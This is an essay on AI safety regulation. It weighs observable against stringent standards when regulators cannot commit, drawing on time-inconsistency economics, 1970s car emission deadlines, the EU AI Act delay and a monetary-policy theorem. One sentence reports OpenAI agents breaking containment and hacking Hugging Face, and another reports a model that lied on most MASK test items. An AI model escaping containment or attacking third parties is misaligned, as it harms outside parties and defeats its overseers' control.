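# Observable or Stringent Safety Standards for AI Developers When the Regulator Cannot Commit

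## Two kinds of safety standard and two kinds of observation

A government that wants to keep advanced AI models (the trained programs behind systems such as ChatGPT) from helping someone cause mass casualties can write its law in two ways. It can prohibit companies from releasing any model whose chance of enabling mass harm exceeds a stated level. Or it can require companies to publish a plan for managing the danger and to report serious incidents to a public office within a few days. The limit on risk directly addresses what the government cares about, but nobody can yet measure that chance very precisely. The second kind of rule is easier to check, since anyone can see online whether a company has published a plan, but the plan may be useless.

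New York's legislature included both demands in the version of the RAISE Act that it first passed, which AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The bill barred large companies from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required them to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. It defined critical harm as at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, by certain routes. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's note, leaves the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. A numerical limit would go further, but no major jurisdiction has set one, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically.

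California chose the checkable kind of standard. Its 2025 law, SB 53, treats transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The obvious defence of that choice is that a government cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. A less familiar defence is that if developers doubt the regulator will enforce what it announced, a cruder standard that everyone can see may produce more safety than a better one that developers don't expect to be enforced.

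### Stringency and tightness

Here, a developer is a company that trains and releases advanced AI models and must meet the standard. The regulator is the public body that applies the standard, whether a specialist agency or an attorney general with the power to sue. A standard is any requirement that a developer can meet or fail to meet.

One standard is more stringent than another if it would produce more actual safety were developers to obey it. A standard can therefore be very stringent even if every developer ignores it. Stringency depends on how much the standard demands and how closely meeting it tracks actual safety. The second quality is called tightness, a term from monetary economics. *The Advantage of Transparency in Monetary Policy Instruments* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2006) uses it for how closely a policy instrument is linked to inflation. Here it means how closely a standard is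 linked to safety.

A safety standard can be hard to meet without tracking safety closely. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse 99% of the dangerous requests in a published benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Perhaps few models would pass. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's scores on safety benchmarks do not indicate how it will perform after deployment, and that regulators are wrong to treat such tests like crash tests for cars. That is probably too sweeping, since a regulator can surely learn something from a very bad score. Even so, a developer could meet the 99% requirement without making the public much safer.

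A standard can also be tight but low. A law that forbade release whenever a model had more than a one-in-ten chance per year of enabling mass harm would be perfectly tight, because it limits the danger itself, but it would allow the release of models that nobody would call safe. *Bounding the Black Box* gives aviation as an example of a standard that is both tight and high, where expert consensus settled on a failure rate of one in a billion.

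A hypothetical example shows how the two sources combine. If test A requires a score of 90 and each point adds 0.1 units of safety, complying adds 9 units. If test B requires a score of only 40 but each point adds 0.5 units, complying adds 20. Test B is therefore the more stringent standard, even though it requires a lower score.

Checkable standards usually rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for safety. The best-known proxy in AI policy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with 10^26 as a common threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding shows models above that threshold to be especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object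 to proxies in general, which the law uses routinely, but they argue that this one is poor and getting worse.

Lists of required procedures raise the same difficulty in another form. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that under the EU's AI Act a regulator can verify that a developer ran tests, completed its documentation and reported incidents without judging the quality of any of it. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how well the drafters predicted which procedures would prevent harm, and they can be wrong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The duty to report was clear enough, but it did not cover an event that most people would call a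 safety failure.

### Who can see what

"Observable" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean that the regulator can see whether a standard is met, or that the public can see whether the regulator acted on a violation. For example, a restaurant inspector can see whether a kitchen is clean, but passers-by can't tell whether the inspector did anything about a filthy one unless there is a notice on the door.

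Compliance is observable when the regulator can easily and reliably tell whether a developer meets the standard. Enforcement is observable when developers, courts and the public can tell whether the regulator applied the standard. A rule can have either property without the other, as four stylised examples show.

| | Outsiders can see whether the regulator enforced | Outsiders cannot see whether the regulator enforced |
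|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can readily see whether the developer complied** | Published compute threshold | Confidential audit |
| **Regulator cannot readily see whether the developer complied** | Public incident register | Duty of reasonable care judged in private |

A compute threshold could require developers to list publicly, before release, every model trained with more than a published number of operations. The regulator can check the number against the developer's computing records. Outsiders know the threshold, so if a famously large model is missing from the list and no penalty follows, they can infer that the regulator chose not to enforce the rule. This only works if everyone agrees on how to count operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan give reasons to doubt that they do. Does the computing power that generates artificial training data count? If a training run fails and restarts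 from a checkpoint, does the repeated part count twice? Developers would have an incentive to choose the answers that keep a model just under the threshold. Each unsettled question moves the threshold towards the bottom row.

An audit is an examination of a developer's compliance by the regulator or an outside party. It costs more than reading a number off a list, but a competent auditor with access to internal records can tell the regulator a great deal. If the regulator keeps the findings confidential and does not act on them, competing developers, the courts and the public learn nothing, while the audited company learns that failing has no consequences. California passed laws in September 2026 on who may conduct AI audits, but they do not require any developer to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

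A public incident register reverses the situation. Anybody can read the entries and see whether a penalty or a fix followed, but the regulator cannot easily tell whether the register is complete, because a developer with no entries may have had no incidents or may have kept quiet about them. The advocacy group ARI made a broader version of this complaint about California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that with no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The register in the table is also more open than existing systems. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps incident reports out of public records and provides for yearly summaries without names. New York's does the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial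 Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A reader of such a summary could not match an incident to a penalty, which puts both states' systems in the right-hand column.

That leaves the duty of reasonable care, under which a developer must take the precautions that a sensible developer would take. Deciding whether it did so requires expert judgement about its tests and safeguards. If an official makes that judgement in private, outsiders do not see the reasoning or, perhaps, the result. But the duty does not require the judgement to be private. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a duty of reasonable care and would have had the attorney general seek damages for breaches. In open court, everyone could see the regulator's decision to act and the outcome, even though it would be just as hard to determine what the developer had done.

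A government can therefore often move a rule between the columns by changing what the regulator must publish. Moving it between the rows is harder, because that depends on what the rule requires and how good the measuring tools are. Publication can also expose trade secrets and weaken security. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time of his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat what to disclose and to whom as separate questions. They lean towards public disclosure in many cases because they think journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

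The table does not show how tight a proxy each standard is. For example, it places a compute threshold among the most visible standards, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a loose proxy.

### Commitment

On Monday, a parent tells a teenager that the family's weekend at the lake is off unless the schoolwork is done by Friday. On Friday it isn't done, but the cabin is paid for, the younger sister has packed, and cancelling now would punish everybody without improving the schoolwork, so the family goes. A teenager who has seen this happen before can predict on Monday that the trip will go ahead, and does no schoolwork.

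The parent may have been entirely sincere but lacked commitment. For a regulator, commitment means the ability to bind itself now to enforce later, even when enforcing has become unattractive. An honest, competent and well-funded regulator can still lack this ability.

The wording of the threat also matters. A parent who demanded that things be "in order" can decide on Friday that they more or less are, but has much less room to do so after demanding "all five worksheets handed in", particularly if the sister heard the threat and can count the worksheets. However, the number of worksheets handed in is a poorer guide to whether the teenager has learned anything. A regulator faces much the same tradeoff when choosing between a limit on unreasonable risk and a duty to publish and report.

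Weak commitment can change which standard is best. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict limit on risk would yield 10 units of safety if all developers obeyed it, and a duty to publish and report would yield 4. A regulator that everyone trusts to enforce its rules should choose the strict limit. Now suppose developers expect the regulator to waive the strict limit when it would constrain them, so only one in five obeys it, while four in five obey the duty to publish and report because a waiver would be embarrassing. The strict limit now yields 2 units and the duty 3.2, so the duty is better unless more than 32% of developers obey the strict limit. The choice therefore depends on whether visibility raises compliance, and by how much.

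Observable compliance is useful to any regulator, including a perfectly reliable one, because a regulator cannot punish violations it cannot detect. Observable enforcement is valuable mostly when the regulator might not keep its word. Kehoe and Atkeson reached a related conclusion when they studied whether monetary policy should be guided by the exchange rate or by money growth. They found that tightness is always desirable, while transparency becomes desirable when a government cannot commit. Applying this idea to AI developers is an inference, not a theorem.

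A model of AI regulation can easily take for granted that the regulator will be willing to impose penalties, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) does. The paper sets up a game between a regulator, the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum standard "with strict penalties for non-compliance". In the model, weak standards that bind only the specialists reduce safety in a wide range of settings. The paper does describe well-chosen rules as a commitment mechanism, but for the companies rather than the regulator.

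### Why the question is pressing for AI

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Bommasani and colleagues say that the leading AI companies hold the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, major developers scored an average of 47% for what they disclosed about risks and 31% for what they disclosed about the measures taken against them. Those scores predate the state laws of 2025 and 2026, and disclosure may have improved since. If a standard is hard to verify, the regulator depends on the companies it regulates for the evidence against them. Because developers know more, a regulator that would rather not act can also easily say that the evidence was unclear.

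Tests and thresholds also become outdated quickly. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from time spent "thinking" about each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside the bill's compute threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandated transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

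Choosing between the standards is harder because a fixed, visible proxy becomes less stringent as the technology advances. A flexible standard can stay stringent, but a regulator that is free to reinterpret it can also use that freedom to let a developer off.

Governments also want their AI industries to succeed. The US federal government, worried about overregulation, has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. International meetings have shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A regulator inside such a government may have to hold back a leading national company's model while foreign rivals release theirs. Even a regulator that announced the rule sincerely would find this unattractive, and developers know it.

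## Why regulators abandon standards they have announced

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a certain flood plain. Once people have built houses there, though, it will want to protect them, even if that takes expensive dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build houses there even after the government announces that it will build no levees, and the government then builds the levees.

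Kydland and Prescott (1977) used this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* to explain time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but its author will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

The government in this example is honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assumed policymakers who agree on what is good for society and know what their actions will do. Such policymakers still do worse than they could, because people decide where to build according to what they expect the government to do later. Once the houses are built, the government has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice influenced where people built.

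The algebra shows what the government leaves out. Over two periods, it chooses policies π₁ and π₂ while people choose actions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. Write X₁ and X₂ for the functions that describe how people respond to policy, with X₁ depending partly on the π₂ that they expect. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ at which

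∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

This term is the effect of the expected policy on people's early actions, multiplied by what those actions are worth to society. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that people would not have built. It is zero only if expectations don't affect early actions or early actions don't affect welfare.

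### How a developer can earn a waiver by doing nothing

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, applied the idea to rules that require investment before they take effect. He had cars in mind, and extending his model to AI developers is an inference, but the steps carry over easily. The regulator announces a standard that will apply in, say, three years, and developers decide how much to spend on meeting it. Shortly before the deadline, the regulator reviews their progress and either keeps or relaxes the standard. Developers must then take expensive last-minute measures to close any remaining gap. A carmaker might have to stop selling some of its larger cars, and an AI developer might have to delay a release or switch off some of a model's abilities.

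In Kleit's model, an early improvement of F costs a × F², a late improvement of H costs b × H², and society values each unit of improvement at v. With the invented values a = 1, b = 2 and v = 4, the best plan for society is two units of early improvement and one of late, so the regulator announces a standard of 3.

| What happens | Safety reached | Cost to the developer | Society's benefit minus the cost |
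|---|---|---|---|
| Developer invests 2 early, regulator keeps the standard | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer invests nothing early, regulator keeps the standard | 3 | 18 | −6 |
| Developer invests nothing early, regulator relaxes the standard to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the developer has invested nothing, a regulator that cares about public welfare will relax the standard, because keeping it would do more harm than good. The developer foresees this, so it invests nothing and pays 2 instead of 6. If it had been certain that the regulator would insist on 3 regardless, it would have minimized its costs by investing the full two units early, and the regulator would not have had to impose the cost of 18.

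An AI regulator would have to consider many people besides the developer. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that the people who benefit from AI in medicine, farming, education and industry are too numerous and vocal for any administration to hold back development indefinitely. He is writing about restraining the technology as a whole, which is much more demanding than requiring safeguards on one model, so his pessimism may not extend to ordinary safety standards. But keeping a model off the market does more harm as more people come to rely on it.

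Real companies cannot be sure how the government will respond. Kleit supposes that an agency always wants to enforce a rule because it answers to the legislators who championed it. The president weighs the cost to the whole country and may be strong enough to overrule the agency. In Kleit's numerical examples, firms comply only if the chance of a strong president is below a threshold, which is at most about 55%. The threshold is about 43% when late improvements cost six times as much as early ones, and 20% or less when the government cares little about the future. Kleit also found that firms that do not comply miss the standard by a wide margin, because a near miss would give the president too little reason to step in. By the same logic, an AI developer hoping for leniency would have an incentive to stay far from compliance.

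This is worse when the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models such a regulator, which also cannot commit. The industry then has an incentive to underinvest, according to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006). (Kleit, citing a 1985 draft, grouped Yao with authors who assume that the government can commit, so the draft may have made a different assumption.) A regulator that knows less than AI developers do would likewise struggle to tell whether a developer that missed the standard had really tried.

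Rivalry between companies can have the opposite effect. In Puller's model, a company that can meet a standard more cheaply than its competitors wants the standard to be strict, because strictness raises their costs. His example is Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. Such an industry may even develop more clean technology under a regulator that cannot commit than under one that can. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so this could matter a good deal, but only if at least one of them pulls ahead on safety and they do not all agree to go slowly on it.

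### The car deadlines of the 1970s

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, D.C. Circuit, 1973). Congress knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, so it added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch", which let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable.

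Carmakers warned of catastrophe. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, called the bill "a threat to the entire American economy", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* on the Cry Wolf Project's campaign site. According to Resilience, carmakers pressed Congress and the courts for delay, but they also worked with suppliers such as Corning Glass to develop catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas chemically.

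In spring 1972 five manufacturers applied for a suspension of the limits, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all in May. Only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to comply, so he relied on projections. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to him but refused to order the suspension itself, as ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) notes. Ruckelshaus granted the suspension two months later.

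The economic cost of enforcement weighed heavily in his ruling, which is reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The court had concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension was riskier than wrongly granting one, because refusal might have "grave economic consequences". Some 28% of the non-farm workforce made its living from cars. Kleit's regulator faces the same choice between enforcing a standard and suspending it once firms have failed to meet it.

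Ruckelshaus set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

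He expected the Californian limits to force manufacturers to fit converters to all their new passenger cars there, and so to learn to mass-produce converters before 1976. If the original limits were a tenth of the 1970 levels, the interim limits for the other states required cuts of roughly 63% and 56% instead of 90%.

The full standards did not take effect in 1976 either. By March 1975 they were due for the 1977 models, and Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, was deciding whether to suspend them for another year, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). Congress later extended the deadline to 1981. *Radical Technology-Forcing* finds something similar under the Act's general air-quality deadlines, where pressure for new methods faded as it became clear that the EPA would give way.

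Several analysts have claimed that carmakers deliberately slowed innovation to delay the standards. Puller lists Yao among them, as well as Gerard and Lave (2005), whose *Implementing technology-forcing policies* is a history of the Act's effect on cars. The postponements fit the theory well, but its simplest form predicts that carmakers would have invested nothing, and Kleit points out that they did eventually install the controls. Carmakers must have taken the threat at least partly seriously, and they had reason to, since Ruckelshaus had refused them once and then halved the hydrocarbon limit within a year. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total new car sales, even though the limits tightened sharply in 1975 and again from 1979 to 1981.

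### The EU and Anthropic in 2026

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This is only a related example, because the duties concern particular uses more than the training of the most advanced models.

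The timing resembles an episode that Kleit describes. Congress set fuel-economy standards in 1975, carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the affected model years began. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so refusing relief would have forced manufacturers to restrict which cars they sold. In Europe, a company that spent heavily to be ready by August 2026 may now be worse off than one that guessed correctly and waited, so more companies may wait next time.

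Regulators may also abandon a standard because the government changes. Koonin recounts that the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI standards in January 2025, and that its own June 2026 order left sharing models with federal evaluators voluntary. Time inconsistency would tempt even a government whose aims had not changed to abandon its standards. The two are hard to separate for a developer deciding whether to invest, since either gives it reason to doubt that today's standard will survive.

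Companies also have trouble keeping their own promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had committed to pause if a model became dangerously capable before suitable safeguards were ready, but it removed that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher reports two senior figures' reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a watchdog's account. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

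Anthropic's pledge was easy to keep while models were too weak to trigger it, and became harder to keep as they improved. As Gallagher points out, this was partly because the pledge bound no other company. A regulator with authority over every domestic developer could remove that part of the difficulty, though foreign competitors would remain.

Karnofsky's remark also suggests that a company can retreat from its rule without changing it, by concluding that the model in question is not dangerous enough to trigger it. A regulator applying a limit on "unreasonable risk" could do the same, and outsiders would find this harder to notice than a published change of policy.

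### Telling a revision from a retreat

Some standards turn out to be mistakes, and a regulator ought to change them. By 1975 there was concern that the new emission controls might increase sulfuric acid in car exhaust. President Gerald Ford proposed holding back from stricter car standards that year, citing this danger, fuel economy, the cost to consumers and unemployment in the car industry, according to a document in the Ford Presidential Library. At a White House briefing, the record of which is also in the library, an official said that the sulfur issue had made the administration "rethink the entire question". That worry was new, but carmakers had been warning Congress about the economy since 1970. When an announcement combines old and new reasons, it is difficult for outsiders to judge how much each one mattered.

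One way to judge a reason for abandoning a standard is to ask whether it would still hold if developers had invested as much as the regulator had hoped. Evidence that a safeguard is itself harmful would still hold. The complaint that enforcement would now be ruinous might not, since it may be ruinous only because developers expected to be let off and invested too little.

It also helps to know whether any company has met the standard. In 1973 Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell cars with unusual engines that needed no catalytic converter and could pollute less than seemed possible with conventional engines. Ruckelshaus accepted that such engines could meet the limits, but the industry could not have switched to them quickly enough to satisfy demand. This was a reasonable ground for delay, and a narrower one than a lack of technology.

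The evidence may also come from the companies that want the delay. At a hearing whose record appears in Michigan in the World, a speaker complained that carmakers relied on a National Academy of Sciences report whose data came primarily from carmakers. New information can also justify a stricter standard, so it is a bad sign if every revision loosens the rule just before a deadline.

By these tests, the European postponement looks partly justified. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Outsiders can check this, and it would have been true however much companies had invested. It is less clear that the problem required a 16-month delay for the first group of duties. Anthropic's change looks more like a retreat. The company may have learned that its rivals would not make similar pledges, but it always knew it had rivals and that a pause would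 be costly.

Precise wording makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a developer has kept to its standard. Gallagher reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, a figure anyone could compare with the limit, and said that the limit did not apply to coding models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some safeguards that its own framework appeared to require, it said that the wording was ambiguous. Two outside commentators disagreed, but there was no independent body to settle the dispute.

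### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety standard can do damage even when it is enforced, if it is weak and binds only the specialists who adapt a general model, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, the developer and the specialist can both add safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and customers pay 4 for each unit of safety in the finished product. The two companies split this revenue equally, whereas in the full model they bargain over the split. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, the product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 3.

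Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer therefore adds nothing and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

Suppose instead that the regulator requires the developer to add at least 1.2 and the specialist to bring the finished product to at least 2.4. Each company adds 1.2 and earns 3.36, more than it earned without regulation, and the product is safer. Each had added too little before because it bore the full cost of its own effort but received only half of the revenue. The two requirements let each company count on the other's effort.

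These results depend on the strict penalties that the model assumes. If both companies expect the regulator to waive both floors, they return to a safety level of 2 and lose the gain. An unexpected waiver can reduce safety further. If only the specialist faces a floor, and the regulator waives it after the developer has added nothing, the specialist will add only 1 unit. The product then reaches a safety level of 1, half of what the companies would have achieved with no rule. The waiver cases are extensions of the model's formulas, not findings of the paper.

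## The formal case for observable standards when promises are weak

Many economists have thought that a government with a poor record on inflation should promise a fixed exchange rate, because anyone can look up the rate and see whether the government has kept its promise. Persson and Tabellini agreed that exchange rates were easy to observe, but wrote in 1994 that they knew of no convincing argument that this made them a better way to earn trust. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe tried to provide such an argument in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument* (2007).

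Their theorem is about central banks. Nobody seems to have published a version about safety regulation, so applying it to AI developers is an inference, and some of the theorem's assumptions fit developers badly.

### A bank that is tempted to surprise people

In the model, people set their wages at the start of each period according to the inflation they expect, and the central bank then chooses its policy. The bank dislikes inflation, but it would also like the economy to produce more than normal. It can only achieve this by causing more inflation than people expected. Its loss in each period is

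½[(π − x)² + (π − x − ȳ)² + π²],

where π is inflation, x is the average rise in wages and ȳ is the extra output that the bank would like. Suppose that ȳ is 2, and leave out random events for now.

| What happens | Inflation | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| People expect zero inflation and the bank delivers it | 0 | 2 |
| People expect zero inflation and the bank surprises them | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| People expect the bank to give in to temptation and it does | 2 | 4 |

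The promise of zero inflation is time-inconsistent, because the bank does better by breaking it after people have set their wages. But the bank faces the same people in the next period, and if they stop trusting it, it loses 4 per period instead of 2. If the bank values the next period at least a quarter as much as the current one, losing trust for good costs it at least as much as the 0.67 it gains from one surprise. Its reputation can then substitute for a commitment, as long as people notice when it breaks its promise.

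### Tight and transparent instruments

Whether people notice depends on the instrument, meaning whatever the bank controls directly. Atkeson and colleagues describe any instrument with two equations:

s = a + ν

π = s + ω

Here a is the bank's action and s is what the public sees. The control error ν is the random gap between a and s. The linkage error ω is the random gap between s and the inflation that follows.

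An instrument is tight if the two errors together vary little. It is transparent if the control error varies little, so that people can work out what the bank did.

Exchange rates have no control error, since everyone can see them, but they have a linkage error because foreign inflation also affects prices at home. Money growth has the opposite problem. People can look up how much money is circulating, but disturbances in the financial system also affect that figure, so if money grows too quickly, people can't tell whether the bank intended it.

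If the bank can commit, only tightness matters (Proposition 1 in the paper). The bank's loss from random errors is 1.5 times their variance, so if the variance is 1 for money growth and 2 for the exchange rate, the losses are 1.5 and 3, and the bank should use money growth. It does not matter that people cannot see what the bank is doing, because the bank cannot depart from its rule.

If the bank cannot commit, transparency also matters (Proposition 6). When the two instruments are equally tight, every equilibrium (stable pattern of behaviour) in which the bank uses money growth in at least one period is worse than some equilibrium in which it always uses the exchange rate.

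### Why noise leads to undeserved punishment

Suppose a restaurant's customers cannot see the kitchen, and even a clean kitchen occasionally makes somebody ill. If customers always blamed illness on bad luck, the owner could save money by cleaning less. Customers therefore stay away for a while whenever people fall ill. This gives the owner a reason to keep cleaning, but it also means that a clean restaurant sometimes loses customers. If customers could see the kitchen, they could stay away only when it was dirty.

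The central bank's position is similar. To deter it from creating surprise inflation, people must respond to high inflation in a way that hurts the bank, even though high inflation sometimes happens when the bank has done nothing wrong. With a transparent instrument, people can reserve the worst response for broken promises. The bank then keeps its promises, so the worst response never happens. Transparency also strengthens the threat, because a bank that breaks its promise is certain to suffer for it.

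An earlier version of the paper, *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Atkeson and Kehoe 2001), works out the best outcome when the bank uses money growth. The bank keeps money growth low until, by bad luck, inflation rises above a cut-off. People then demand higher wages, and inflation stays high until it passes an even higher cut-off, when the cycle starts again. Economists had already used similar reasoning to explain why cartels occasionally have price wars.

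Everybody in the model knows that the bank behaved properly during the low-inflation phase. They demand higher wages anyway, only because they expect high inflation next, and once wages have risen, high inflation becomes the bank's best choice. But if bad luck never had this effect, the bank would not keep inflation low.

### Limits of the theorem

If money growth were only slightly tighter than the more transparent exchange rate, the exchange rate would still be the better instrument, but Atkeson and colleagues say that a large enough difference in tightness would reverse this. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a government should choose whichever instrument is most visible.

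If people learn exactly what the bank did one period later, transparency still has an advantage when the bank is impatient. If the bank cares enough about the future, the advantage disappears, and the bank does as well with either instrument as it would if it could commit. Giving people a second noisy signal of the bank's actions does not remove the advantage.

The theorem compares the best equilibrium under each instrument. But the model has many equilibria, and the paper leaves open how people would reach the best one, which matters a lot for safety regulation.

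Choosing the visible instrument does not prove that a government is trustworthy, either. Atkeson and colleagues describe a related model by Herrendorf in which the public already believes strongly that the government can commit. In that model, governments choose a fixed exchange rate whether or not they can commit, so the public cannot use the choice to tell them apart. Atkeson and colleagues think their own model suits countries whose governments have had "chronic problems committing to good policies". Most new AI regulators have no record of either keeping or breaking commitments.

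Finally, a government can sometimes have both tightness and transparency. Atkeson and colleagues prefer the interest rate, which is as visible as the exchange rate and which a central bank can make tighter by designing its policy well. Their model implies that countries without the financial markets to support an interest rate policy should use the exchange rate instead, and they find that poorer countries have tended to do so.

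### Translating the theorem to safety

In the translation, the regulator takes the place of the central bank, and the developers take the place of the people who set wages.

| Monetary model | Safety regulation |
|---|---|
| Promise of low inflation | Promise to enforce the standard |
| Surprise inflation | Waiver granted after developers have prepared |
| Control error | Gap between what the regulator did and what outsiders see |
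| Linkage error | Gap between the standard and actual safety |
| People demand higher wages | Developers stop preparing |

Transparency here means that outsiders can observe enforcement. The theorem supports observable compliance only indirectly, to the extent that outsiders who can see that a developer broke a rule can also see that the regulator did not penalize it.

In the two equations, inflation follows from what the public sees, but safety depends on what the regulator does, whether or not anyone sees it. Atkeson and colleagues also consider a version in which the outcome depends directly on the action, and the result still holds. Their model also differs from safety regulation in that a tight instrument reduces random variation around a given average, whereas a stringent safety standard raises the average itself. The example below therefore uses a single number to represent everything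 that makes one standard better than another.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two standards. One is a strict limit on the risk a model may pose. The other is a public test with an official list of the models that have passed, so anyone can see whether a company is selling a model that hasn't passed.

The risk limit is worth v = 10 to the regulator in each period in which developers prepare for it and the regulator enforces it. Waiving the limit brings a one-off gain of g = 3, perhaps because a leading company can release its model on time. Outsiders cannot see a waiver, but they sometimes see a bad sign, such as a serious incident or a leaked report. The chance of a bad sign is p = 0.2 if the regulator enforces the limit and q = 0.6 if the regulator waives it.

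A waiver therefore raises the chance of a bad sign by 0.4. To outweigh a gain of 3, each bad sign must cost the regulator at least 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 in lost future trust. But bad signs also appear in 20% of the periods in which the regulator did its job, which costs it 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 per period on average. The best value that it can sustain is thus 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. In general, it is

v − pg/(q − p).

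Suppose the public test is worth only 9 per period when the regulator enforces it. Outsiders always see a waiver and never mistake enforcement for one, so p is 0 and q is 1, and the regulator gets the full 9. A regulator that cannot commit should therefore choose the public test, even though it would choose the risk limit if it could commit. This assumes that developers do not game the test. If gaming reduced the test's value below 8.5, it would lose its advantage.

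More informative signs reverse the result. If the chance of a bad sign is 0.1 when the regulator enforces the risk limit and 0.8 when it waives the limit, the limit sustains 9.57 and beats the public test.

Dividing through by p shows that the loss from undeserved punishment equals g divided by (q/p − 1). For a given g, it therefore depends only on how many times as likely a bad sign is after a waiver as after proper enforcement. The loss is 1.5 if a bad sign is three times as likely and 0.43 if it is eight times as likely. In this example, the risk limit beats the public test only if a bad sign is more than four times as likely after a waiver. Incidents that happen to careful and careless developers alike are therefore poor evidence about the regulator, even when they are alarming.

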